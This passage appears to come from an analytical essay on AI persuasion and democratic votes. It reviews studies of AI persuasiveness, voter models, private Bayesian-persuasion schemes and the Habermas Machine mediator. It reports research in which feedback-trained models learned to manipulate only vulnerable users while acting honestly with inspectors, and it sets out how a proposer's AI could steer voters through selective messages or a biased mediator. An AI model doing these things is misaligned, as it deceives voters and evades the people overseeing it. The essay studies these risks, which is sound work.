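On these figures, a person would hear roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in the most persuasive kind. If 50,000 residents each had one of the most persuasive conversations before a vote, the system would make over 300,000 inaccurate claims in private, far more than any election office could correct.

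The false claims do not seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, who worked on both studies, says in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If that is right, a city could demand accuracy without making honest proposers much less persuasive, because a model could make fewer claims and check each one. But a proposer that wants to be as persuasive as possible still gains from making extra claims, even if some are false.

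One side may also get worse information than the other. In the American election experiment, models that supported Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than models that supported Harris, although Lin and colleagues had told both to base their case on facts. Twelve other models showed a similar gap. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute such differences to imbalances in what the models "know". There was no such gap on psychedelics, which suggests that the problem varies by subject. A city would therefore have to check accuracy separately for each side of each question.

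### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Political campaigns already employ skilled persuaders, so an AI advocate might add little unless it is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compares the two across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a position on British policy, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated the position again.

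| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI, studied which of their own conversations had worked, and saw what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement after coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

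Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. A proposer can win a majority more easily if nearly half of the opponents who take part in a conversation switch to the proposer's side, at least for the moment.

The AI also did better than human canvassers when the decision cost participants money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, while talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Giving up part of a small bonus is easier than accepting a smaller water supply, but donations are better evidence than survey answers that the conversations affected what people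 did.

The format may have favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as real campaigners can. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade and could not use their voice or presence in typed messages, so a neighbour talking face to face may be more persuasive than a champion debater was in this format.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

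The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to reply. The AI wrote 294 words and began to answer in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some models to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds per message. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a range from −1.7 to +1.6.

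The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining difference between AI and human persuaders. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it cannot show which matters more.

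A city could copy this limit, but that would reduce the AI's influence less than the comparison with debaters suggests. The AI moved opinion by about 14 percentage points without the limit and about 10 with it. The slower AI would still match a coached champion debater, and it could talk with every household on the same evening. If 100 volunteers each gave ten hours, a campaign against the plan could hold about 4,300 conversations of 14 minutes.

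Whether making many claims counts as manipulation depends partly on why it persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. In both cases the AI gives her reasons. The third possibility is that she takes the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. A proposer that relied on this would be exploiting a weakness in her judgement.

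The data do not settle which explanation is right, but they show that participants were poor judges of accuracy. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect that it had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Voters therefore cannot be expected to protect themselves by noticing an AI system's factual errors.

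### How much remains by polling day

Most of the effect faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

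More of the persuasive effect survives over shorter periods. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues questioned participants in their American candidate experiment again. People who had moved further during the conversation were still further from their starting point, by roughly a quarter of the original change on a cautious estimate. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups gave a similar figure, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They describe no follow-up for the ballot measure, so the 22.7-point gap reflects opinion immediately after a conversation and may be a poor guide to a vote held a month later.

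A proposer could counter this fading by holding the conversations in the last days before the vote, or by holding several with each person. None of these studies establishes whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, since people might tire of them or might hear new arguments each time. With mail or online voting, a system that can see when a resident opens her ballot could start a conversation at that moment.

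### From paid participants to voters

Participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and the British researchers recruited theirs from a pool of paid online workers. Few residents would spend 14 minutes discussing pressure valves with a utility without pay, and both teams led by Hackenburg name this reluctance as a barrier to AI persuasion outside experiments. The imagined city's system has an advantage over a political party because residents already have reasons to contact it, such as asking about a bill, and those conversations could turn to the graduated rule.

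AI persuasion could decide a close vote even if it reached only a modest share of voters. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, the share of participants who said they would vote for Carney rose by 5.0 pp after a conversation with a model that supported him. If a fifth of the electorate had such a conversation just before voting, and their votes shifted as much as those participants' stated intentions did, the overall result would move by one point. That would have been enough to reverse the Swiss vote on married couples' taxes. If they had the conversation ten months before the vote and kept only 14% of the change, as in the 2026 follow-up, the result would move by about 0.1 points.

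Telling people they are talking with an AI is unlikely to reduce its persuasive effect much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI labels did not make messages less persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues found that Canadians who already trusted AI changed their preferences more. Those people are probably also the most willing to use a chat service.

The largest difference between the ballot-measure experiment and a real campaign is that each participant heard an AI argue one side and nobody answer it. In Druckman's framing experiments, people who also saw the opposite description were largely unaffected by the first, and rival arguments might likewise cancel out some of an AI's influence. But a new fact remains relevant after someone hears the other side, even if a description can lose its force once she sees the alternative. Two advocates' influence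 also cancels out only if the same people hear both. If the proposer's system talks with 60% of residents and its opponents reach 5%, most residents hear only the proposer's case.

Equal access to AI would not by itself make such a contest fair. Persuasion depends so heavily on the number of checkable claims that the side with more data has an advantage. The water system can cite the pressure in every street for the past ten years, while a residents' group may have only what the utility publishes. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions their models will argue for. If the residents' group has to rent its AI advocate from the firm that built the water system, that firm also controls the group's main tool for opposing the system's proposal.

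AI systems have already begun to talk with voters in real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of campaigns using them for two-way text conversations, and a 2026 case study by the company Convos on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A win after such a campaign is weak evidence that the conversations worked, because the candidate might have won anyway. Since ballots are secret, a campaign would have to measure the effect on votes by contacting voters only in randomly chosen precincts and comparing the official counts with those in the other precincts. It would need a great many precincts to detect a one-point change, which is large enough to decide a close referendum.

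## What a proposer gains by modelling each voter

The AI persuaders in those experiments knew little about the people they talked to, but a utility has years of meter readings, payment records and chat logs for every household. It could use this data to build voter models, which predict how a particular person will vote or respond to a message. Their value depends on their accuracy and on whether the utility can send residents different messages in private.

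### Simulating people from long interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate the person. They then compared the model's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the person's own.

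The first version of the paper reported a relative accuracy of 85%, meaning that the model matched people's answers 85% as often as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. A revised version uses a 2026 model and gives more comparisons.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
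| Demographic facts, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to the question | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative accuracy overstates how good the simulations are. Always guessing the most common answer, with no information about the individual, would score 75% on that scale. Demographic facts improved on this guess by only about one percentage point. Interviews and survey answers together improved on it by 13.5 points, roughly two thirds of the possible improvement.

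Much shorter interviews would achieve most of this. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text averaged about 1,300 words, which a utility's chat service could collect from a customer over a few complaints.

The interviews did not help to predict what people did with money. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, making decisions such as how much to share or contribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for simply predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players chose the most profitable option more often than real people did. A system that relied on them might predict that residents would vote for lower bills when many would give up a few dollars for a rule they thought fair.

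### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Researchers and companies call an AI model of a real person a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked each person and their twin the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
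|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer came to the person's, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and correlations were lower on political questions than on others.

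These results are much weaker than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the tests differed. Park and colleagues predicted answers to one survey partly from answers to other questions in the same survey, and their interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten. Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies on subjects as varied as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, but that may not explain much, since Peng and colleagues tried several models and never got a correlation above 0.232.

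The water system would therefore probably predict residents' votes poorly the first time it proposed a graduated cut. By the fifth vote on water, it would have their answers to similar questions and might do much better. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their votes on previous ones. A secret ballot would keep part of this record from the system, unless residents told its chat service how they voted.

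A proposer can also use predictions that are wrong about everyone. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their feeling of losing control at 2 and 4 out of 7, while the digital twins that model them predict 3 and 5. Both predictions are one point too high, but they put the two people in the right order. If a system has time to call only 5,000 residents, the order may be enough to pick those closest to changing their minds.

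### AI stand-ins on real ballots

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026) gave language models the profiles of voters who took part in such a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau in 2023, and of voters in three American presidential elections. They then compared the models' ballots with the real ones.

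In the presidential elections, the models' choices matched the voters' 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, where voters could choose among many projects, the match was 5.7%. Predictions of the overall result were better, because some individual errors cancelled out. Under counting rules designed to give groups of voters a proportional share of the budget, the predicted winning projects matched the actual winners about 70% of the time on average.

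The presidential figure is probably a poor guide to a vote on water, because party loyalty would do little to predict such a vote. In Aarau, predictions worsened most when Majumdar and colleagues withheld the kinds of project a voter favoured. Withholding political interest made the least difference. A proposer would therefore gain more from asking residents about water than from buying a general political profile.

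A model that predicts most individual votes correctly can also make large errors about particular groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly in the same three presidential elections, but their estimates for some groups were off by ten percentage points or more. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer did not help, because the model made the same mistake each time. Instructing it to be fair could double the error for a group. A proposer that trusted such estimates could propose a plan that voters would reject.

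The models are also more accurate for some people than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports more accurate predictions for participants who were younger, liberal or more educated. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education and income. Richer data may reduce this problem. In Park and colleagues' survey test, the gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points when they replaced demographic facts with interviews and survey answers. Poorly modelled residents may be harder to target, but a system that designs rules from simulated votes could also overlook what they want.

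### Whether tailored messages persuade better

Even an accurate voter model helps with persuasion only if different people need different messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this on 1,862 Americans with messages about immigration, and on 1,819 with messages about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 wrote a generic message for some participants and, for others, a message tailored to details such as their age, religion, occupation and party.

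The AI messages and conversations generally moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring made no clear difference. The experiments could reliably detect gains of about 1.5 to 2 points, so a smaller gain from tailoring may have gone unnoticed. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments but presented them differently, so GPT-4 apparently tailored the wording more than the arguments.

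In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human opponent who lacked them.

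This figure combines the effect of personalisation with the difference between GPT-4 and a human debater, but other researchers have misread it as the effect of personalisation alone, for example in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). When Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without the personal facts, the odds were 48.7% higher with them, with a 95% range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. They first reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error.

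The *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to measure small gains. They tried three methods:

- giving the model a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it
- training the model on conversations that included this information and nine other facts, such as age and party
- using the same information to select the most persuasive reply at each turn

The effect without personalisation was 8.5 percentage points. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

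The three studies' results are more consistent than their main findings suggest. Argyle and colleagues' study could not have detected a gain of about half a point. The range in Salvi and colleagues' direct comparison is wide enough to include no gain, a small gain and a large one. The *Levers* estimate is the most precise, and it is compatible with the results of the other two studies.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the small gain to how similarly people respond to the same message. If a fact about water pressure persuades one resident, it will probably persuade her neighbour too. Another likely reason is that a chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what someone tells it during the conversation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* had raised the possibility that personalisation helps more in conversations than in single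 messages. The *Levers* results make a large advantage of that kind less likely, at least with the information those models had.

A gain of 0.43 percentage points could still matter in a very close vote. If the system talked with everyone and votes shifted as much as opinions did, that gain would be about half the change needed to reverse the Swiss vote on married couples' taxes. But the system would gain far more by talking with more residents than by tailoring what it said to those it already reached.

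Changing the tone of a conversation may have even less effect on what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which researchers varied an AI's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charitable giving. This changed how much people trusted the AI and felt empathy, but didn't consistently change their donations. A city could not rely on surveys of residents' trust to show whether the system was influencing their votes.

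None of these experiments tested the most useful information a utility could give a resident, which is what she would have paid last summer under the graduated rule. That estimate might persuade her better than a message written for her age group, and it would help her judge the rule. Sending estimates becomes manipulation if the system sends them only to people whose bills would fall and lets the others believe that theirs would fall too.

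### Learning whom to manipulate

A system can learn to target people without anyone building a voter model for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

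The researchers tried to reduce the manipulation with continued safety training and with a second model that filtered out problematic replies during training. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, where manipulation sometimes became subtler. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence that training on feedback can produce selective manipulation than that the tactics would work on real people.

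Selective manipulation would be hard to detect from average opinion. If a tactic moved 2% of residents by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by 0.4 points. That is close to the average gain from personalisation in the *Levers* experiments, although nothing in those experiments suggests that a few people accounted for it. For a city, a small advantage spread over everyone may be tolerable, but serious deception of one resident in 50 is not.

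Inspectors could also miss it. If they read 20 conversations chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that none involves a vulnerable resident. With 100 conversations, the chance is still 13%. Inspectors using test accounts would miss it too if they posed as confident, well-informed customers, because the system would have learned to treat such customers honestly.

### How private messages help bad proposals pass

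A proposer can also gain by choosing which residents to encourage, even if the message is the same for all of them. Economists study this problem as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides in advance how its messages will depend on the truth, and the receivers understand that policy and update their beliefs rationally.

Suppose the water system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 300 are good for residents and 700 are bad. The system knows which are which and wants them all to pass. Residents know only the proportions and the system's policy for recommending proposals. Each resident votes yes if a proposal seems at least as likely to be good as bad, so without recommendations they would reject everything.

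If recommendations are public, the system can recommend all 300 good proposals and 300 of the bad ones. A recommended proposal is then equally likely to be good or bad, and residents approve it. This gets 300 of the 700 bad proposals approved, or about 43%. No other public message can get more of them approved, because residents approve a proposal only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad, and there are only 300 good ones.

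Now suppose there are three residents, two of whom must vote yes, and the system can write to each privately. It recommends every good proposal to all three. When it wants to pass a bad one, it recommends it to only two of them, chosen at random. It can do this 450 times:

1. The 450 bad proposals require 900 recommendations, or 300 to each resident on average.
2. Each resident also receives recommendations for the 300 good proposals.
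3. Whenever she receives one, the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, so she votes yes.

The system now passes 450 of the 700 bad proposals, or 64%. With public messages it had to persuade all three residents, but now it has to persuade only the two whose votes it needs. Similarly, the proposer who paid credits paid just enough residents to win a majority.

To find the limit for any electorate, let *s* be the share of voters who must approve and *p* the probability that a bad proposal passes. Each voter can receive a recommendation for at most 3/7 of the bad proposals, or she will stop following them. Averaged over all bad proposals, then, at most 3/7 of the electorate votes yes. Since every bad proposal that passes needs a share *s*,

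*p* × *s* ≤ 3/7, and therefore *p* ≤ min(1, (3/7)/*s*).

The system can reach this limit by choosing the required number of voters at random each time.

| Messages and voting rule | Bad proposals that pass | All proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Public, under any of these rules | 43% | 60% |
| Private, half of a large electorate | 86% | 90% |
| Private, two thirds | 64% | 75% |
| Private, three quarters | 57% | 70% |
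| Private, unanimity | 43% | 60% |

If a bad proposal harms residents as much as a good one benefits them, public recommendations leave them no worse off than rejecting everything, since they approve equal numbers of each. Private recommendations under majority rule lead them to approve 600 bad proposals and 300 good ones, so they would have done better to reject every proposal, even though each resident responded sensibly to her own message.

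A voter model can increase the gain when residents differ. Suppose resident A in the group of three will vote yes if a proposal has at least a one-in-three chance of being good, while B and C still require even odds. The system can recommend 300 bad proposals to A and B, and another 300 to A and C. This meets all three residents' thresholds and passes 600 of the 700 bad proposals, or 86%. If the system cannot tell which resident is A and keeps choosing pairs at random, it can pass only 64%.

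Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara showed in *Persuading Voters* (2016) that a proposer can also exploit differences between voters with public messages that appeal to different winning coalitions. Under simple majority rule, this can leave most voters worse off than if the proposer had no influence. A majority may then prefer a supermajority rule, because it forces the proposer to provide better information.

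In *Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2019), Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko worked out the best private messages for several goals, including winning a required share of a group. *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent* (2018), by Arjada Bardhi and Yingni Guo, covers votes that must be unanimous, when the proposal's value may differ from voter to voter. If the proposer can tailor each voter's evidence to everyone's interests, it gives the most demanding voters just enough reason to approve, while more lenient voters gain. Requiring unanimity removes the advantage of private messages in the example above, but a city of 100,000 people could hardly let any one of them block every plan.

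### Voters who ask when their vote matters

The limits for private messages assume that each resident acts on her own message without considering when her vote would decide the result. If she did consider this, she would ignore a recommendation from the scheme that passes 64% of bad proposals, because her vote is decisive only when the proposal is bad. When a proposal is good, all three residents receive a recommendation, so no single vote decides the result. When exactly two receive one, the proposal is bad and each of their votes is decisive.

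But a system that expects this can do even better with different messages:

| Type of proposal | Recommended to all three | Recommended to two | Recommended to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 good | 297 | 3 | 0 |
| 700 bad | 693 | 0 | 7 |

Suppose each resident expects the others to follow their recommendations. If she receives one, her vote is decisive only when exactly one other resident has also received one, and such a proposal is always good. She therefore votes yes, although she knows that most recommended proposals are bad. If she doesn't receive one, her vote is decisive only when exactly one other resident has, and such a proposal is always bad, so she votes no. All 300 good proposals pass, and so do 693 (99%) of the bad ones.

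Under unanimity, the limit remains 43%, because a vote decides the outcome only if everyone else votes yes. Under any weaker rule, strategic voting can make private messages more powerful. This result is fragile because it depends on residents trusting one another to follow the recommendations, and on reasoning that few people would apply to a water bill. Residents might also coordinate on rejecting everything.

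### Voters who compare messages

Residents can protect themselves more simply by showing one another their messages. In the scheme that passes 64% of bad proposals, the system recommends every good proposal to all three residents. If one resident receives no recommendation, the proposal must be bad, and the others will vote no once she tells them.

Changing the scheme would not restore the system's advantage. Once everyone has seen all the messages, they work like one public message. If residents then vote on what they have learned together, no scheme can pass more than 43% of bad proposals. This includes the scheme for strategic voters, who would see that everyone had received a recommendation and that 70% of such proposals were bad.

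In a large electorate, people can compare only a few messages, but that may be enough to expose the scheme. Suppose the system recommends each bad proposal to half of the residents, and one recipient asks five other residents chosen at random. The chance that all five also received the recommendation is only about 3%. If the rule requires a two-thirds majority, the chance rises to 13%, because the system must send the recommendation to more people. A supermajority therefore makes the scheme less profitable but somewhat harder to discover.

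Residents rarely talk to people chosen at random. The system could recommend a bad proposal to whole streets at a time, so that neighbours saw no contradiction. To plan this, it would need to know who talks to whom, which customer records and chat logs might partly reveal. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) notes that the best private messages for winning a supermajority can be computed efficiently. But it proves that finding the best messages can be intractable when the sender uses channels that can reach several people and the goal combines several such targets. A proposer may not need the best plan, though, if an approximate one wins the vote.

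Real messages are also harder to compare than the recommendations in the model. A system that wanted to hide a bad proposal would be unlikely to warn anyone. It would write only to the residents whose votes it needed, so the others would have to recognise its silence as a clue. They could not be sure what the silence meant, because an honest utility might also contact only some customers to save money.

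## The Habermas Machine and AI inside a deliberation

Residents can expose selective messages by comparing them, but an AI system could also run the discussion where they compare them. Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine that helps small groups find common ground. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

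### How the machine writes a group statement

A caucus mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The Habermas Machine does this in writing, usually for five people at a time, and spends about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each participant writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft 16 possible group statements.
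3. A second, smaller model predicts from each participant's opinion how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats this process to produce several statements. Participants rank them, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Participants criticise that statement in private, and the machine writes revised versions in the same way.
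7. Participants rank the revised versions and then choose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares the strength of the chains of victories linking the statements. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote, so a popular position cannot lose merely because the machine drafted several versions of it.

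The machine therefore has a narrow model of each participant, based on what she has just written. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election, which combines these models' predictions with the voting rule, did more than any other component to win participants' endorsement.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

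The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were not professionals, and this experiment left out the stage of criticism and revision, so it does not show how the machine would compare with an experienced facilitator who could talk to the group.

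### Agreement and minority views

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 has a gap of 20 percentage points, and one that splits 4 to 1 has a gap of 60. In the three main experiments, the gap grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to one member joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

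Reading other people's opinions does not seem to explain this. In a separate experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not increase. In an exploratory analysis, groups also moved closer together when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation rather than from AI.

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the machine's statements still reflected minority views. The researchers used another language model to place opinions and statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of the members, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism.

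This extra weight protects minorities, but it could reward people who exaggerate their objections. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere and that regular users might learn to manipulate it. They call for red teaming, in which testers try to manipulate the machine. The voting rule counts only the order of a participant's preferences, so claiming to feel strongly gives her no extra votes. However, an exaggerated opinion could still distort the model's prediction of her ranking.

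### A trial with a sample of the UK population

The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic position. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, again in small groups with the machine as mediator. Agreement rose as it had in the earlier experiments. Opinion seemed to shift in the same direction across groups on five of the nine. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

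A 12-point rise that crosses 50% would reverse the result of a vote, so it matters whether the machine caused it by favouring one side. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of its statements and the direction in which groups moved. This is reassuring, though 200 people are too few to rule out a small bias. The members also heard no experts, and because their answers had no effect on policy, nobody had much to gain by influencing the machine or its operators.

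### Scale, translation and access

A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, so nearly everyone affected by its decision takes no part in it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could let far more people deliberate because it can summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost. It can also translate as people write, simplify technical language and help those who struggle to put their views into words. Town halls tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and people who speak the language poorly. In the imagined city, a night-shift nurse could write to the assembly in Tagalog at four in the morning about her water use.

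According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), 50 randomly chosen residents of a district in Seoul deliberated on climate policy while other citizens sent in opinions through an online platform. AI helped those citizens clarify their submissions, then sorted and summarised the submissions for the 50 residents.

Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers to include everybody in the deliberation itself. A thousand residents could form 100 online tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

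Layers would also give power to whoever assigns the seats. If each level simply followed its majority, a position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters:

6 × 6 × 6 = 216

216 well-placed residents out of 1,000 could determine the result. The Habermas Machine looks for common ground rather than following majorities, which should make this harder, but a system that can predict each resident's preferences could calculate where to seat them to sway the outcome. The city could prevent this by assigning seats by lot.

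### How a mediator could steer the group

The same predictions that help a mediator find agreement would also help it to favour one side. In the imagined city, a group of five might consider three statements about the drought:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Repair leaks first | Graduated cut | Equal cut |
| 2 | Graduated cut | Repair leaks first | Equal cut |
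| 1 | Equal cut | Repair leaks first | Graduated cut |

Repairing leaks beats the graduated cut by 3 votes to 2 and the equal cut by 4 to 1, so it wins. If the operators tell the system not to draft a statement about leaks, the graduated cut beats the equal cut by 4 to 1. The group now looks more united than it would have with the full list, and the voting rule has worked correctly throughout.

Members could ask for the missing option when they criticise the winner, but the system also writes the revisions. They would be safer if anyone could add a statement and the system had to include it in the vote unchanged.

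An operator could also have the system choose whichever likely winner suits the operator best, as it could with the money-saving water rules. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) explores how to train language agents to stand in for participants in the same kind of search for consensus. With accurate stand-ins, an operator could rehearse the whole discussion and discard any approach that led the group to reject the operator's plan.

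Members could also be manipulated through the choice of facts they are given. The Habermas Machine does not check facts or call experts, but Tessler and colleagues discuss adding an AI adviser that searches the web or draws on approved documents. In an ordinary assembly, organisers choose the witnesses, but all members hear the same ones. An AI adviser could privately give each member different facts, and nobody would know what the others had heard.

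A single instruction can bias such an adviser. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined the "Explain this post" feature on the social network X, where the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts. They ran Grok on posts about abortion, following X's published code. The context Grok added was more likely to support the position of posts that opposed abortion than of posts that supported abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one of X's guidelines for the model.

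### Bias in summaries and edited messages

Summaries can mislead even if nobody intends them to. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving out a group from misstating its position. A summary of the water debate might omit people on home dialysis, or report that they accept the graduated cut when they asked for an exemption. An affected resident could spot either error, but other readers could detect the omission only by reading the original submissions.

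*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests 18 language models on this task. To study minority opinions, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives. They also asked each person whether she thought her opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well the summaries represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

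People who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions unusual in content also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. The gaps are modest, however, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48).

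There was little overlap between people who felt alone in their views and people who made rare arguments. Many of those who felt alone had said fairly common things, and those with rare arguments often did not realise they were unusual. A city that asked only people who felt alone in their views to check a summary would therefore miss many of the opinions the summary was most likely to leave out.

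AI can also change the opinion a person expresses before anyone else reads it. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the posts in a particular direction, such as towards support for gun control, and models from different companies had largely similar biases.

In their mathematical model, small edits can add up as people influence one another. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and at each step a person's opinion becomes

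*λ* × (her starting opinion) + (1 − *λ*) × (the average opinion she reads from others)

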